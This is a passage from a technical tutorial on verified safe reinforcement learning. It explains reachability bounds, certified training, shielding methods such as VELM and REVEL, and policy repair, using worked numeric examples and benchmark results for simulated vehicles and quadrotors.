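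The result depends on α. With α = 0, the upper bound in the example is 1.2 again and the gradient vanishes. A refinement called α-CROWN therefore adjusts each α to tighten the final bound. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so this adjustment cannot make the bound wrong.

### Taylor models for continuous motion

CROWN bounds functions, but a vehicle's motion between control steps follows differential equations. Flow* encloses that motion in *Taylor models*, each of which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

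Suppose s lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and we want to bound s² − 2s. The Taylor model is s = 1 + 0.1z, where z lies between −1 and 1. Then s² is 1 + 0.2z plus an error between 0 and 0.01. Subtracting 2s = 2 + 0.2z cancels the terms in z, so s² − 2s lies between −1 and −0.99, which is its true range. Interval arithmetic bounds s² and 2s separately and gives the wider range −1.39 to −0.59.

To follow a differential equation over a short time, the tool guesses a polynomial solution and looks for an error interval that confirms itself. For example, let a quantity x shrink at a rate equal to its own size, starting from some x₀ between 0.9 and 1.1. A first guess for the next tenth of a second is x₀(1 − t), with an error between −0.001 and 0.006. The true solution satisfies

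x(t) = x₀ − ∫₀ᵗ x(τ) dτ

Inserting the guess on the right-hand side gives x₀(1 − t) again, with a new error between −0.0006 and 0.0056. Because this range lies inside the assumed one, a fixed-point argument guarantees that the true solution lies within the guess. If the new range had been larger, the tool would have widened the assumed range and tried again. The true error here never exceeds 0.0054.

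### DiffReach

DiffReach, the tool behind *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, combines CROWN and Taylor models in one differentiable calculation. At the start of each control interval, CROWN bounds the action the network can choose. A Taylor model then tracks the motion until the next control step while the action stays constant. If the dynamics are a network that predicts one step at a time, CROWN alone is enough.

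Combining the two methods required a common format. The number of terms in an ordinary Taylor model can grow, which makes it poorly suited to graphics processors. Shen and Chou keep only a constant, a linear part and an error interval, with an optional second-order part that multiplies state and time. This format describes a band between two parallel planes, but CROWN's upper and lower bounds usually have different slopes, so DiffReach forces them to have the same slope.

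The restriction loosens the bounds, as the one-neuron policy shows. The narrowest band of this kind around the neuron runs from (2/3)s to (2/3)s + 1/3. At θ = 0.5, the upper bound on s′ becomes 0.867 instead of 0.7, so the proof fails. It succeeds only once θ reaches 0.6, although the policy is safe from 0.4. However, the restriction keeps the network's output a Taylor model in the same variables, so later steps can still cancel terms, as in the example of s² − 2s. Earlier combinations of the two methods typically converted the Taylor model into a box before each network calculation, which discarded the dependence on those variables.

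For training a controller, Shen and Chou minimise

L_track + λ · (mean over runs of log(1 + V))

L_track measures how far the network's actions and the resulting states deviate from recorded runs of an existing controller, and λ sets the weight of the second term. V is the sum of the box widths over every step and state variable. For a dynamics network, the prediction error replaces L_track.

Unlike the abstract safety loss, this loss contains no safety rule. It rewards small reachable sets wherever they are, so a set inside an obstacle scores as well as one of the same size in open space. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that the system avoids collisions, although narrow sets make a later proof easier. The logarithm prevents very wide boxes from dominating the loss. A small change in V affects the loss about 500 times less when V is 1,000 than when V is 1.

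Shen and Chou's curriculum begins with one-step predictions and lengthens the horizon on a logarithmic schedule while shrinking the starting boxes from a large size to the desired one. The curriculum that Gowal and colleagues used for image classifiers enlarges the boxes instead. Shen and Chou do not compare the two orders, so it is unclear whether the direction matters.

In tests on 1,000 random starting sets for each task, training with this loss produced much tighter reachable sets and only slightly worse tracking or prediction. DiffReach was about 100 times faster than a version of CROWN that propagates bounds jointly across all the time steps, but its bounds were slightly looser. That comparison used an untrained dynamics network with three layers of 96 neurons and a horizon of ten steps. The speed-up matters because training may need the bounds thousands of times.

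The largest system was a swarm of six quadrotors coupled by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables. DiffReach took 0.2 seconds to bound 100 steps of the swarm's motion. Its bounds on the position variables were on average 1.37 times as wide as the ranges found from 100,000 sampled runs. Sampling underestimates the range, so the true overestimate was, if anything, smaller.

Long horizons remain difficult. When Shen and Chou extended the continuous-time quadrotor task to five times its usual length, 42 percent of the runs became unstable, with reachable sets of infinite volume. Splitting each starting box into eight parts along the roll, pitch and yaw angles reduced the unstable share to 24 percent. Among the runs whose reachable sets stayed finite, the median ratio of computed volume to sampled volume fell from 18.6 to 6.2.

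### Extending the proof step by step

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) had already used differentiable bounds to train directly for a safety rule. It adds a safety loss based on these bounds to the loss of an ordinary safe reinforcement learning algorithm. It models the dynamics with small ReLU networks that have two layers of 6 to 16 neurons.

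Training proceeds in phases. In phase k, the algorithm tries to prove that no state at step k is unsafe. It divides the starting set into a grid, finds the cells for which the proof fails, and trains on those cells until they pass or the phase reaches its limit on attempts. An update that makes step 20 safe may make step 12 unsafe, so the algorithm stores every cell that came close to a violation, along with the step where this happened, and keeps these cells in the loss during later phases.

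Differentiating the bounds over 50 steps would require keeping all 50 steps in memory. Wu and colleagues cut the horizon into blocks and use the box at the end of one block as the input to the next. The gradient covers only the last block, so memory use no longer grows with the total horizon, but an update ignores how θ affected the box that enters that block. In a lane-following task with a horizon of 20 steps, twenty rounds of training took 25 seconds with this method and 186 seconds without it. At 5 steps, the two times were almost the same.

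A single policy may still fail for some starting states. Wu and colleagues group the unproved cells by the kind of violation, such as which obstacle causes it, and fine-tune a copy of the policy for each group. At startup, the machine looks up its state in a table and uses the policy that has a proof for that state. In the three-dimensional quadrotor task, one policy covered 74.7 percent of the starting region for the full horizon, and several policies together covered all of it. In the two-dimensional tasks, a single policy covered about 97 percent.

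The table compares their method with the best of five other safe reinforcement learning methods in each column. The proved horizon is the largest number of steps for which the verifier could prove safety from every starting state.

| Task | Proved steps, best other | Proved steps, Wu and colleagues | Reward, best other | Reward, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 8 | 80 | 383 | 214 |
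| Vehicle avoidance | 13 | 50 | 393 | 401 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 14 | 50 | 411 | 401 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 8 | 50 | 374 | 364 |
| 3D quadrotor | 4 | 15 | 145 | 122 |

The proved horizon is a strict measure because one unproved corner of the starting region can shorten it. In lane following, the rival method with the highest reward had a proved horizon of only 7 steps, although the verifier could prove its policy safe for 80 steps from 99.8 percent of the starting region. Wu and colleagues' policy also covered the remaining 0.2 percent but earned 44 percent less reward. The gap is larger in the quadrotor tasks. With moving obstacles, the verifier could not complete a 50-step proof from any part of the starting region for four of the five rivals.

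The proofs also cover only short periods. A quadrotor step lasts 0.02 seconds, so proofs over 50 and 15 steps cover 1 second and 0.3 seconds of a ten-second episode. For whole episodes, the evidence comes from testing, in which ten million sampled runs per task produced no violation.

### Training on bounds or on counterexamples

In their May 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues compare certified training with training on counterexamples. They report that counterexample training often needs a carefully designed starting point and may produce a network that is hard to verify even if it is correct. In a two-dimensional quadrotor task, a model from certified training took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

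That is a single comparison of verification time rather than of the chance of obtaining a proof. The setting also differs from VEL's. The tutorial's training methods produce a controller together with a certificate, such as an energy-like function that must decrease at every step. The verifier then checks one step from every state in a region instead of following boxes through time, so errors do not build up.

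The tutorial's version of certified training combines the two methods. It divides the region into boxes and writes the condition as g > 0. The loss is the average over all boxes of max(−g_low, 0), where g_low is the verifier's lower bound on g in each box. If training fails to raise g_low above zero in some box, the algorithm splits that box, which tightens the bound. Counterexamples can add another term to the loss, and they are easier to find in small boxes.

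### When the gradient misleads

Loose bounds can do worse than slow training down. They can reverse the direction of the update. Take the original scalar policy a = −θs with s between 0.9 and 1.1, and require s ≤ 0.8 at each of the first four steps instead of only the first. The table shows what plain interval arithmetic calculates at θ = 0.5:

| Step | Largest true state | Upper end of the box | Slope of the upper end in θ |
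|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.770 | 0.870 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 0.539 | 0.779 | −1.06 |
| 3 | 0.377 | 0.834 | −0.60 |
| 4 | 0.264 | 1.075 | +0.59 |

The true state shrinks by a factor of 0.7 per step, but the width of the box grows by a factor of 1.7. By step 4, the box consists mostly of error, and stronger control increases that error. The loss is the violation at step 4, so gradient descent reduces θ. If θ falls below 0.473, the policy actually breaks the rule at the first step. Random search doesn't help, because it would measure the same slope of +0.59.

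A horizon curriculum delays this problem. Training on one step, then two, then three can reach θ = 0.6, which passes all three. But at step 4, no value of θ passes with plain intervals. A Taylor model avoids this because it keeps the two occurrences of s together and gives the exact range at every step.

If the bounds overflow to infinity, they provide no usable gradient. In Shen and Chou's tests on quadrotor dynamics, bounds from the interval-based tool immrax overflowed in up to 95 percent of cases. Wu and colleagues clip their bound loss to a reasonable range to keep training stable, but a loss clipped at its upper limit also has zero gradient.

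A loss can also be flat when the bounds are finite, as with the one-neuron policy under interval arithmetic. Both perturbed policies then have the same loss, so random search also returns a gradient estimate of zero. Splitting the set of starting states can restore the slope. For starting states between 0.5 and 1, ReLU(s) is at least 0.5, so the interval bound becomes 1.2 − 0.5θ, which falls as θ increases.

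Because the loss uses max and min operations, its gradient comes only from the worst step and the worst condition. An update that moves a robot away from one obstacle may push it toward another, and the next update may push it back. Smaller updates reduce this back-and-forth, as does the blurring in random search, which mixes the slopes on both sides of a kink. Li and colleagues' loss uses an average, so every unproved box contributes to the gradient instead of only the worst one.

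With a minimum, the gradient moves the box toward the nearest exit from an obstacle, even if that exit leads to a dead end. For a forbidden interval from a to b, Wu and colleagues multiply the two overlaps instead of taking the smaller one:

max(x_high − a, 0) · max(b − x_low, 0)

x_low and x_high are the ends of the reachable interval. Inside the overlap, this product has no kink, but it still favours the nearer exit.

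*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* reports that, for image classifiers, training methods based on imprecise interval bounds consistently outperform those based on tighter bounds. A possible reason is that tighter bounds can change abruptly. Suppose a verifier sets α = 1 when the positive part of a neuron's range is longer than the negative part, and α = 0 otherwise. For the one-neuron policy at θ = 0.5, a starting range from −0.99 to 1 gives an upper bound of 0.7, while a range from −1.01 to 1 gives 1.2. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. Interval bounds avoid such jumps because they change continuously.

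The finding probably does not carry over to control, where errors accumulate from step to step. The four-step example has no provable θ under plain intervals, and the tighter setting in *Design-while-Verify* needed fewer updates. Long horizons seem to require tracking how the variables depend on one another, even if this makes the loss less smooth.

### Choosing a method

Random search suits a policy with tens of parameters and a verifier that takes seconds. It works with any verifier, including one that handles abrupt switching or is available only as a finished program, and its 2N verifier runs can be done in parallel. For a large network, it quickly becomes too slow. At 100 seconds per analysis, the 4,000 runs for one fairly accurate gradient of the 501-parameter network would take more than four and a half days on a single machine. *Design-while-Verify* shows that much rougher estimates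 can work for networks, but only on systems with two or three state variables.

Differentiable bounds are the better choice for neural networks if the tool supports every operation in the policy and the dynamics. Memory then becomes the main limit, because the software must record the calculation it differentiates. Shen and Chou name long horizons and systems with contact or abrupt switching as open problems for their tool. A walking robot is one such system, because its feet strike the ground.

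The gradient and the proof can come from different verifiers. A fast, differentiable verifier can guide thousands of updates, and a slower, sound verifier with tighter bounds can then check the finished policy.

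## Keeping reward and safety proof together as the policy changes

A certificate covers one value of θ, and every update changes θ. In the scalar example, the simple verifier proves the rule at θ = 0.58. If gentle actions earn more reward, the next update may lower θ to 0.55. The certificate then no longer applies, and the verifier computes a loss of 0.025, although every run of the new policy is still safe. Another update, to θ = 0.46, causes real violations.

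Neural networks can lose their safety in the same way. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) started with policies that crossed a frozen lake, a small grid with holes, without falling in. They then trained these policies on a lake with holes in other places. The policies mastered the new lake, but on average only 10 percent of their runs on the old one were still safe.

Verifying the policy after every update and undoing the updates that fail would be slow. VEL's final proof for car following took 5.56 seconds, so checking 100,000 updates at that rate would take more than six days. Practical methods therefore verify less often. VELM, REVEL and PS2-RL let a neural network change freely and apply the proof to a simpler controller or a safety check behind it. ReachECO repairs the policy itself after training ends.

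### A penalty with a growing weight

VELM trains a simple controller to imitate a neural network that earns a high reward, and this controller must also pass verification. Let L_S(θ) be the average deviation of the controller's actions from the network's, and L(θ) the abstract safety loss. VELM minimises L_S(θ) + λL(θ), where the weight λ is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. It alternates two updates:

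θ ← θ − η_θ · (∇L_S(θ) + λ∇L(θ))

λ ← λ + η_λ · L(θ)

The first update improves the imitation and reduces the violation. The second makes violations more expensive for as long as any remain.

Suppose that imitation alone would pull θ to 0.3 in the scalar example, with L_S = (θ − 0.3)². For a fixed λ below about 0.617, the sum is lowest at θ = 0.3 + 0.45λ, which is too small to pass. At λ = 0.4, θ settles at 0.48 with a safety loss of 0.088. Because this loss is positive, λ keeps growing. For every λ above 0.617, the minimum stays at θ ≈ 0.578, the smallest value that passes, because the safety loss is flat for larger θ.

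In practice θ jumps back and forth across the threshold. When θ is just above it, only the imitation loss has a slope, so θ moves down until it crosses the threshold and the safety loss pushes it back up. Each time θ falls below the threshold, λ also increases, which makes the next push stronger. VELM returns a controller only when the safety loss is zero and the imitation loss has converged, so these jumps can delay the result but cannot cause VELM to return an unverified controller. The published procedure has no other stopping condition, and no theorem guarantees that it will stop.

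Multipliers are common in safe reinforcement learning, but they usually enforce a budget d for the average cost J_C:

λ ← max(λ + η_λ · (J_C − d), 0)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this λ as a learned price. It rises when the cost exceeds the budget and can fall once the cost is comfortably below the budget. This drop then makes another violation more likely. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) traced violations during training to such oscillations. The standard update responds only to the accumulated error, so they added terms for the current error and its rate of change.

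*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised challenge, even with a single multiplier. A quadratic penalty on violations is one remedy, but according to *CSPO* (2026) it can make the multiplier grow aggressively and oscillate. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a system to control and compensates for estimated disturbances. VELM's multiplier never falls, because the abstract safety loss is never negative, so VELM avoids the half of the cycle in which the penalty for violations weakens.

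### VELM's training loop

The two updates are one step in a longer loop:

1. VELM runs the current policy on the real system and records the transitions. In the first round, the policy is a network with random weights and nothing protects the system. From the second round on, a shield does.
2. It fits a formula that predicts the next state, and adds a margin ε wide enough to cover every recorded transition.
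3. It trains a neural policy on this model with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. It distils the network into a linear controller that passes verification.
5. It uses the reachable set of the linear controller to build the shield for the next round.

The formula in step 2 can contain addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sines and cosines. For a cart that balances a pole, VELM found that the next position is x + 0.02ẋ, which is the position plus the velocity times the time step. VELM refits the model only when a new transition falls outside the predicted range. This saves a lot of time, but it also means VELM can keep an inaccurate formula for as long as the formula's margin covers the new data.

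The controller in step 4 has the form a = K_t s + b_t, with a separate matrix K_t and vector b_t for each time step t. With four state variables and one action, it has five parameters per step, or 500 for a task of 100 steps. A small neural network has as many, but verifying the linear controller takes much less computation because a linear function introduces no error into a Taylor model. Random search is also needed only for the safety part of the gradient.

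Let S₀, S₁, … be the boxes that the verifier computed for the linear controller. At step t, the shield computes the range of next states for the network's proposed action under the learned model, including the margin. If this range fits inside one of the boxes S₀ to S_{t+1}, the shield applies the network's action. Otherwise, it finds a box S_i that contains the current state and applies the linear controller's action for step i, which leads into S_{i+1}. The state therefore always stays in a verified box.

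For example, let the model be s′ = 1.2s + a with a margin of 0.01, let the linear controller be a = −0.5s, and let the safety rule be s ≤ 1.15. Starting states between 0.9 and 1.1 form S₀, and S₁ runs from 0.62 to 0.78. Suppose that s = 1 at the start:

- If the network proposes −0.2, the next state lies between 0.99 and 1.01. This range fits inside S₀, so the network acts.
- If it proposes −0.35, the next state lies between 0.84 and 0.86, which is in neither box. The shield applies −0.5 instead.

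A state of 0.85 would not break the rule, but the proof does not cover what the linear controller would do from there. The shield can therefore intervene when there is no danger.

As printed, the rule chooses the last box that contains the current state. That could be the final box, for which the linear controller has no further action. An implementation should search only the boxes up to the current step.

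The safety loss changes only the linear controller, not the neural network's weights, and the network itself has no safety proof. Wang and Zhu prove that, for any network, the shielded policy obeys the rule on the real system if the model's margin holds. If distillation fails in some round and the model has not changed, the previous shield is therefore still valid for the new network. A new distillation mainly improves the reward, because a linear controller that resembles the current network needs to override it less often.

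### VELM's results

Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten tasks with five random seeds each. One of their comparisons is with SPICE, an earlier method that also overrides unsafe actions with the help of a learned model. SPICE uses a linear approximation of a neural model and looks only five steps ahead. VELM reduced the number of unsafe steps during training by 99.7 percent relative to SPICE, and after the unprotected first policy it had almost none. The table shows how often each shield intervened:

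| Task | VELM | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7% | 0% |
| Car following | 23% | 78% |
| Obstacle beside the path | 11% | 70% |
| Obstacle in the path | 26% | 34% |
| Driving with a speed limit | 3% | 18% |
| Loop around an obstacle | 17% | 44% |
| CartPole | 12% | 81% |
| CartPole, reward for moving the cart | 16% | 55% |
| CartPole, reward for tilting the pole | 1% | 78% |
| Molecular network (LALO20) | 49% | 79% |

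The last two CartPole tasks reward the policy for moving the cart far from the centre, but the safety rule requires the cart to stay within 0.9 of the centre and the pole within about 11 degrees of upright. The best safe policy therefore operates close to these limits. VELM earned about as much reward as unrestricted SAC on these two tasks and on every other task except LALO20, where the starting states lie near the unsafe region and the shield overrode the network about half the time.

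The comparison probably favors VELM somewhat. The tasks are simulations whose equations can largely be written with sums, products and sines. A machine with friction or flexible parts may not have such a compact formula. SPICE differs from VELM in both its model and its shield, so the 99.7 percent does not measure the benefit of the model or the shield alone.

Building shields took a little over a quarter of VELM's computing time, and fitting models took about 9 percent. Car following was the only task where fitting models took longer than building shields (490 seconds versus 57). The lead car accelerates at random in this task, so new transitions may have contradicted the model unusually often.

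### Projection onto a verified class

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, had already put a verifier inside the training loop with REVEL. At that time, leading tools could not verify a single one of their benchmark networks within half an hour. REVEL therefore verifies only a shield g, which divides the state space into regions and uses a linear controller in each. The proof consists of a set φ that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the shield never leaves. Together with a neural network f, the shield forms the combined policy:

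h(s) = f(s) if all possible next states lie in φ, and g(s) otherwise

Each round has three steps. The *lift* step trains f to imitate g, so the network starts from behaviour that the shield permits. The *update* step changes f by ordinary policy gradients to improve the reward. It doesn't change g or φ, so the combined policy h stays safe however f changes. The *project* step looks for a new shield that imitates h as closely as possible and has its own safety proof. It cuts a region in two, fits a linear controller to each half, and keeps the cut if the imitation improves.

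Each gradient step changes the parameters of these linear controllers, which raises the original problem again. REVEL solves it by verifying a box of parameter values before it takes the step. In the scalar example with the rule s′ ≤ 0.8, a box might contain all θ between 0.5 and 0.7. The product θs is then at least 0.45, so s′ could be as large as 1.32 − 0.45 = 0.87 and the proof fails. REVEL trims the box and tries again. For θ between 0.6 and 0.7, the bound is 1.32 − 0.54 = 0.78, which proves the rule for every value in the box.

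If a gradient step now moves θ from 0.65 to 0.55, REVEL sets θ to 0.6, the nearest verified value. It then verifies a new box around 0.6. Over many steps the controller can move far from where it began, although REVEL verifies only a narrow strip of parameter values along the way.

Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with two other algorithms on ten tasks. DDPG's reward included a penalty for safety violations, while CPO, the algorithm from *Constrained Policy Optimization*, limited their average cost. Each violated the safety rule during training on eight of the ten tasks. On the pendulum, CPO averaged 9,906 violations per run. REVEL's reward was competitive with or better than DDPG's on seven tasks. On four tasks, REVEL also outperformed a version of itself that never updated the initial shield. In car following, this fixed shield braked earliest, while the updated one let the car close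 the gap faster and still avoided a crash.

On eight of ten tasks, REVEL spent an average of 87 percent of its computing time on shields, including 7.7 hours for one obstacle task. On the other two, which had simple safety rules, it spent 5 and 8 percent. REVEL also needs a model built by hand from linear pieces, with upper and lower bounds for functions such as the sine. Wang and Zhu consider this impractical for VELM, whose model can change from round to round.

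Anderson and colleagues also bound how much reward the method loses. Over T rounds, the average cost of the shields exceeds that of the best shield by at most an amount of order

σ√(1/T + e) + β + Lζ

Here σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, e is the error of the projection, β is the bias from sampling, L measures how quickly the gradient of the cost can change, and ζ is the probability that the shield takes over. Only 1/T shrinks with longer training. The term with ζ remains because the network learns nothing useful from actions it did not choose. This matches VELM's weaker reward on LALO20. VELM has a similar bound with extra terms for model error. But the theorem assumes the cost is a convex function of the policy, which may not hold in control tasks, so it explains a tendency but does not guarantee good performance.

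SafeAdapt applies a verified parameter box directly to a neural network. It builds on *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling, 2025), which proposed a method for machine-learning models in general. The designer marks every action that could lead straight into an unsafe state. SafeAdapt searches for the largest box around the current weights in which the network's most likely action in every dangerous state is an unmarked, safe one. It checks this using the total probability p that the network gives to the safe actions. If there are k safe actions and p exceeds k/(k + 1), the most likely action must be safe. With three safe actions, for example, p > 3/4 leaves less than 1/4 for the unsafe ones, while at least one safe action has more than 1/4.

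Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on p that holds for all weights in the box. Further training can then use any gradient method, as long as SafeAdapt moves the weights back into the box after each step. On the frozen lake, this kept all runs on the old grid safe, and the policies learned the new grid as well as unrestricted ones. A common alternative, which only penalises changes to important weights, kept 60 percent of the runs safe.

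However, the guarantee applies to the old grid, not the new one. It also assumes the policy always takes its most likely action. Anisimov and colleagues tested only small grids, where a program can list every dangerous state. The interval bounds become looser for deeper networks, so the verified box shrinks and leaves less room for learning.

### Repair without gradients

Kresse and colleagues object to retraining a policy that fails verification, because retraining changes the policy everywhere and may create new failures. Their method, ReachECO, changes individual actions instead. It works with policies that divide the state space into finitely many cells and assign one fixed action to each. The verifier can then use the exact action for each cell instead of bounding a neural network's outputs.

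ReachECO runs the reachability analysis forward until a box leads to a violation, then searches backward for the last point where a different action would have helped. The car-following task shows why the search may have to go back several steps. Suppose the gap is 11 m, the cars are closing at 40 m/s, and the policy coasts, which earns the highest reward. The gap shrinks to 7 m and then 3 m, and the cars crash on the third step.

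- At a gap of 3 m, even full braking leads to a crash in the next step. ReachECO goes back one step and now looks for two safe steps in a row.
- At 7 m, full braking avoids a crash for two steps, so ReachECO tries this repair. But the forward analysis finds a new crash one step later, because stopping from this speed takes 8 m.
- ReachECO goes back to 11 m and looks for four safe steps. Full braking brings the relative velocity to zero with 3 m to spare.

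Each successful search produces a condition on the actions in certain cells. Different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver searches for one assignment of actions that satisfies all the conditions and stays close to the original policy. If none exists, ReachECO goes further back. After each repair, it repeats the forward analysis from the earliest step that the change could affect.

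Kresse and colleagues prove that every repaired policy ReachECO returns is safe on the model, and that ReachECO always stops, provided that the constraint solver finds a solution whenever one exists. In outline, it stops because each repair adds a condition that the current policy violates, and finitely many cells and actions allow only finitely many policies. It may still stop with the answer "unknown". If the search tries every action, it finds a repair whenever some policy of this type passes the verifier's tests. Trying every action is usually too slow, so the experiments used short lists of alternatives.

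ReachECO repaired all five car-following policies, and their mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The repairs took 19 seconds on average when ReachECO was given only the rule that a collision is unsafe and used full braking as the alternative action. Keeping a record of states from which a collision is unavoidable makes the search much shorter. In a smaller version of the task, the time fell from 163 to 29 seconds when ReachECO collected such states during the search, and to 3 seconds when it was given the braking distance at the start.

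The second benchmark was a docking manoeuvre that takes more than 850 steps. Of three policies, one passed without changes, one needed changes in 5 cells, and one, which was unsafe in tests, needed changes in 3,309, still less than 0.001 percent of all cells. The proofs and repairs took 15 to 65 minutes. In the third benchmark, the car with two obstacles, ReachECO took 42 seconds and never had to plan more than three steps ahead.

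The experiments partly support the objection to retraining. Kresse and colleagues fine-tuned car-following policies for 200,000 steps with STLGym, which rewards a policy for satisfying a formal safety rule on sampled runs. None of the resulting policies was safe in all tests, and some lost much of their reward. But retraining on failures a verifier had found, with the braking distance known, led to a proof for all five policies in 25 seconds on average. This retraining changed 97 percent of the policy's outputs, while ReachECO changed 8 percent with the same information.

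Gradient methods offer reasonable protection against new failures because the abstract safety loss covers every reachable state, so a failure that an update creates elsewhere raises the loss immediately. STLGym has no such signal, so its failure is weak evidence against VEL or VELM. An imitation term like VELM's can also discourage unnecessary changes. Gradient methods handle continuous actions and can improve the reward during the repair, while ReachECO only tries to stay close to the original policy. However, gradient methods have no equivalent of the termination theorem, since the loss may stop decreasing before it reaches zero.

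Engineers can also use a repair to find where a runtime check is necessary. Kresse and colleagues mention 2024 work in which Corsi and others verify a policy in advance to find the regions where a shield must be active. ReachECO goes further by building the correction into the policy, which then needs no separate backup controller.

### A learned backup policy

VELM and REVEL compute an explicit set of safe states, which becomes difficult as the number of state variables grows. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) introduces PS2-RL, which avoids this computation. A state counts as safe if a fixed *backup policy* could bring the system from there to a small, verified region within a time limit without breaking the rule on the way. A computer can check this for the current state by simulating the backup policy. The verified region surrounds an equilibrium,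 such as steady driving in the middle of a lane, and a simple linear controller provably keeps the system inside it.

In the first of two training phases, the backup policy learns to reach the verified region. A run that arrives safely after N steps receives a reward of β^N, with β between 0 and 1, so faster arrivals receive more. Any other run receives nothing. As the backup policy improves, more states count as safe. The backup network needs no proof, because if it fails from some state, the failure shows up in simulation and that state does not count as safe.

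In the second phase, the backup policy stays fixed and another network learns the task. A final layer replaces the network's action with the closest action that keeps the backup available. In car following, full braking can serve as the backup. At a gap of 11 m and a closing speed of 40 m/s, coasting for one more step would make a crash unavoidable. The least braking that still leaves enough distance is about 23 m/s², so the layer would raise the braking from 0 to 23 m/s² rather than to the full 100. Yun and colleagues express the condition through rates of change instead of a single step ahead, so the correction can begin earlier and increase gradually.

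Finding the closest permitted action is a small optimisation problem whose solution the software can differentiate, so the network learns with the correction in place. VELM instead trains the network without the shield and applies it only on the real system.

Yun and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. It had to fly a vertical loop whose top, at 3.5 m, lies above a ceiling of 3 m, so perfect tracking would break the safety rule. The table summarises ten training runs per method with 1,000 test episodes each:

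| Method | Position error (m) | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrange multiplier on average cost (SAC) | 1.94 | 58.6% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 10.62 | 70.0% |
| High fixed penalty (SAC) | 1.14 | 99.9% |
| Safety filter with a hand-designed barrier function | 3.71 | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 1.99 | 100% |
| PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup | 1.34 | 100% |
| PS2-RL with a learned backup | 0.59 | 100% |

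The learned backup policy could recover from 84 percent of task-relevant states, compared with 60 percent for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the share rose from 36 to 69 percent. This gave the task network more room to fly close to the limit.

Yun and colleagues also tested the layer separately from the training, and found that the layer provides the safety while training with it provides much of the performance. When they removed the layer from a trained quadrotor policy, no episode was safe. When they added the layer only after ordinary training, every episode was safe, but the tracking error was 41 to 45 percent larger than when they trained the policy with it.

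The second phase took 12.75 hours on one GPU, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. With two walls as well as the ceiling, the optimisation problem grew from 110 to 312 inequalities, but the decision time rose only to 0.82 milliseconds and all episodes remained safe.

The safety theorem requires a known, deterministic model in which the action enters the equations of motion linearly, and it requires starting states from which the backup policy works. Yun and colleagues suggest that a differentiable simulator could replace the equations. In practice, the layer checks the simulated backup run at only finitely many moments, so safety between them depends on smooth dynamics and a fast control rate. Such conditions matter, since model predictive shielding, which also relies on a backup policy, kept only 97.8 percent of episodes safe in a lane-keeping test.

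### What each method gives up

| Method | What has the proof | Model of the dynamics | Needed at runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| VELM | A linear controller for each time step | Learned formula with a margin | Shield |
| REVEL | A shield made of linear pieces | Fixed, built by hand | Shield |
| ReachECO | The policy itself | Known | Nothing beyond the repaired policy |
| PS2-RL | A small region and the simulated backup run | Known and deterministic | Backup simulation and correction |

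VELM does not guarantee convergence, and its safety proof covers only a finite horizon because the linear controller has no actions after the last step. REVEL's proof can cover an unlimited horizon, but its shield is less expressive than a neural network. If the best behaviour near an obstacle is highly nonlinear, the shield needs many linear pieces to approximate it, and each piece adds verification time.

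ReachECO restricts the policy class most. A grid with 20 divisions per variable has 400 cells for two variables and about ten trillion for ten. ReachECO repairs only the cells that the reachable set touches, but Kresse and colleagues still call higher-dimensional systems the most important challenge. PS2-RL handles ten variables and loses little expressiveness. Yun and colleagues prove that its networks can approximate any continuous policy that the correction layer permits, though a better policy may exist outside that class if the backup policy is weak.

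VELM is the only one of the four that learns its model during training, so it is the natural choice when nobody can write down the equations. Because the model is learned, VELM's proof can become invalid even when the controller stays the same. A single transition outside the predicted range invalidates the proof, and VELM must then refit the model, recompute the boxes and build a new shield.

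## Gaussian policies and worst-case proofs

Most of the proofs so far concern policies that choose one fixed action in each state. In a Gaussian policy, a = μ_θ(s) + σz, the random draw z can be any number, so no finite box contains all possible actions. The simple verifier proved the scalar example safe at θ = 0.58, but adding noise with σ = 0.05 makes the upper end of the next state's box infinite, and the abstract safety loss becomes infinite too. The loss is infinite at every θ, so training can't use it to improve θ.

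Physical limits on the action do not help much. In the car-following task, the relative acceleration can be anywhere from −100 to 100 m/s², so a worst-case analysis has to allow full acceleration toward the front car at every step. From a gap of 50 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, that causes a crash in the tenth step, whatever the policy's mean. For the policy with mean −2v and σ = 10, the first of those ten actions alone is 12 standard deviations from the mean, and the probability of drawing an action that extreme is about 2 in 10³³.

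Ignoring unlikely draws is not safe either, because a run contains many draws. About 0.27 percent of normal draws lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. Over 200 independent steps with one draw each, the chance of at least one such draw is 1 − 0.9973²⁰⁰, or about 42 percent. A robot with six motors makes 1,200 draws over the same steps, which raises the chance to 96 percent. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists rare events over long horizons as an open problem, since worst-case methods either miss them or greatly overestimate them.

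### Noise in actions and noise in parameters

VEL's random search also uses Gaussian noise, but adds it to the parameters θ to estimate a gradient. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the difference between action noise, which changes at every step, and parameter noise, which stays the same for a whole run. VEL uses the perturbed policies only in the verifier, never to control the machine.

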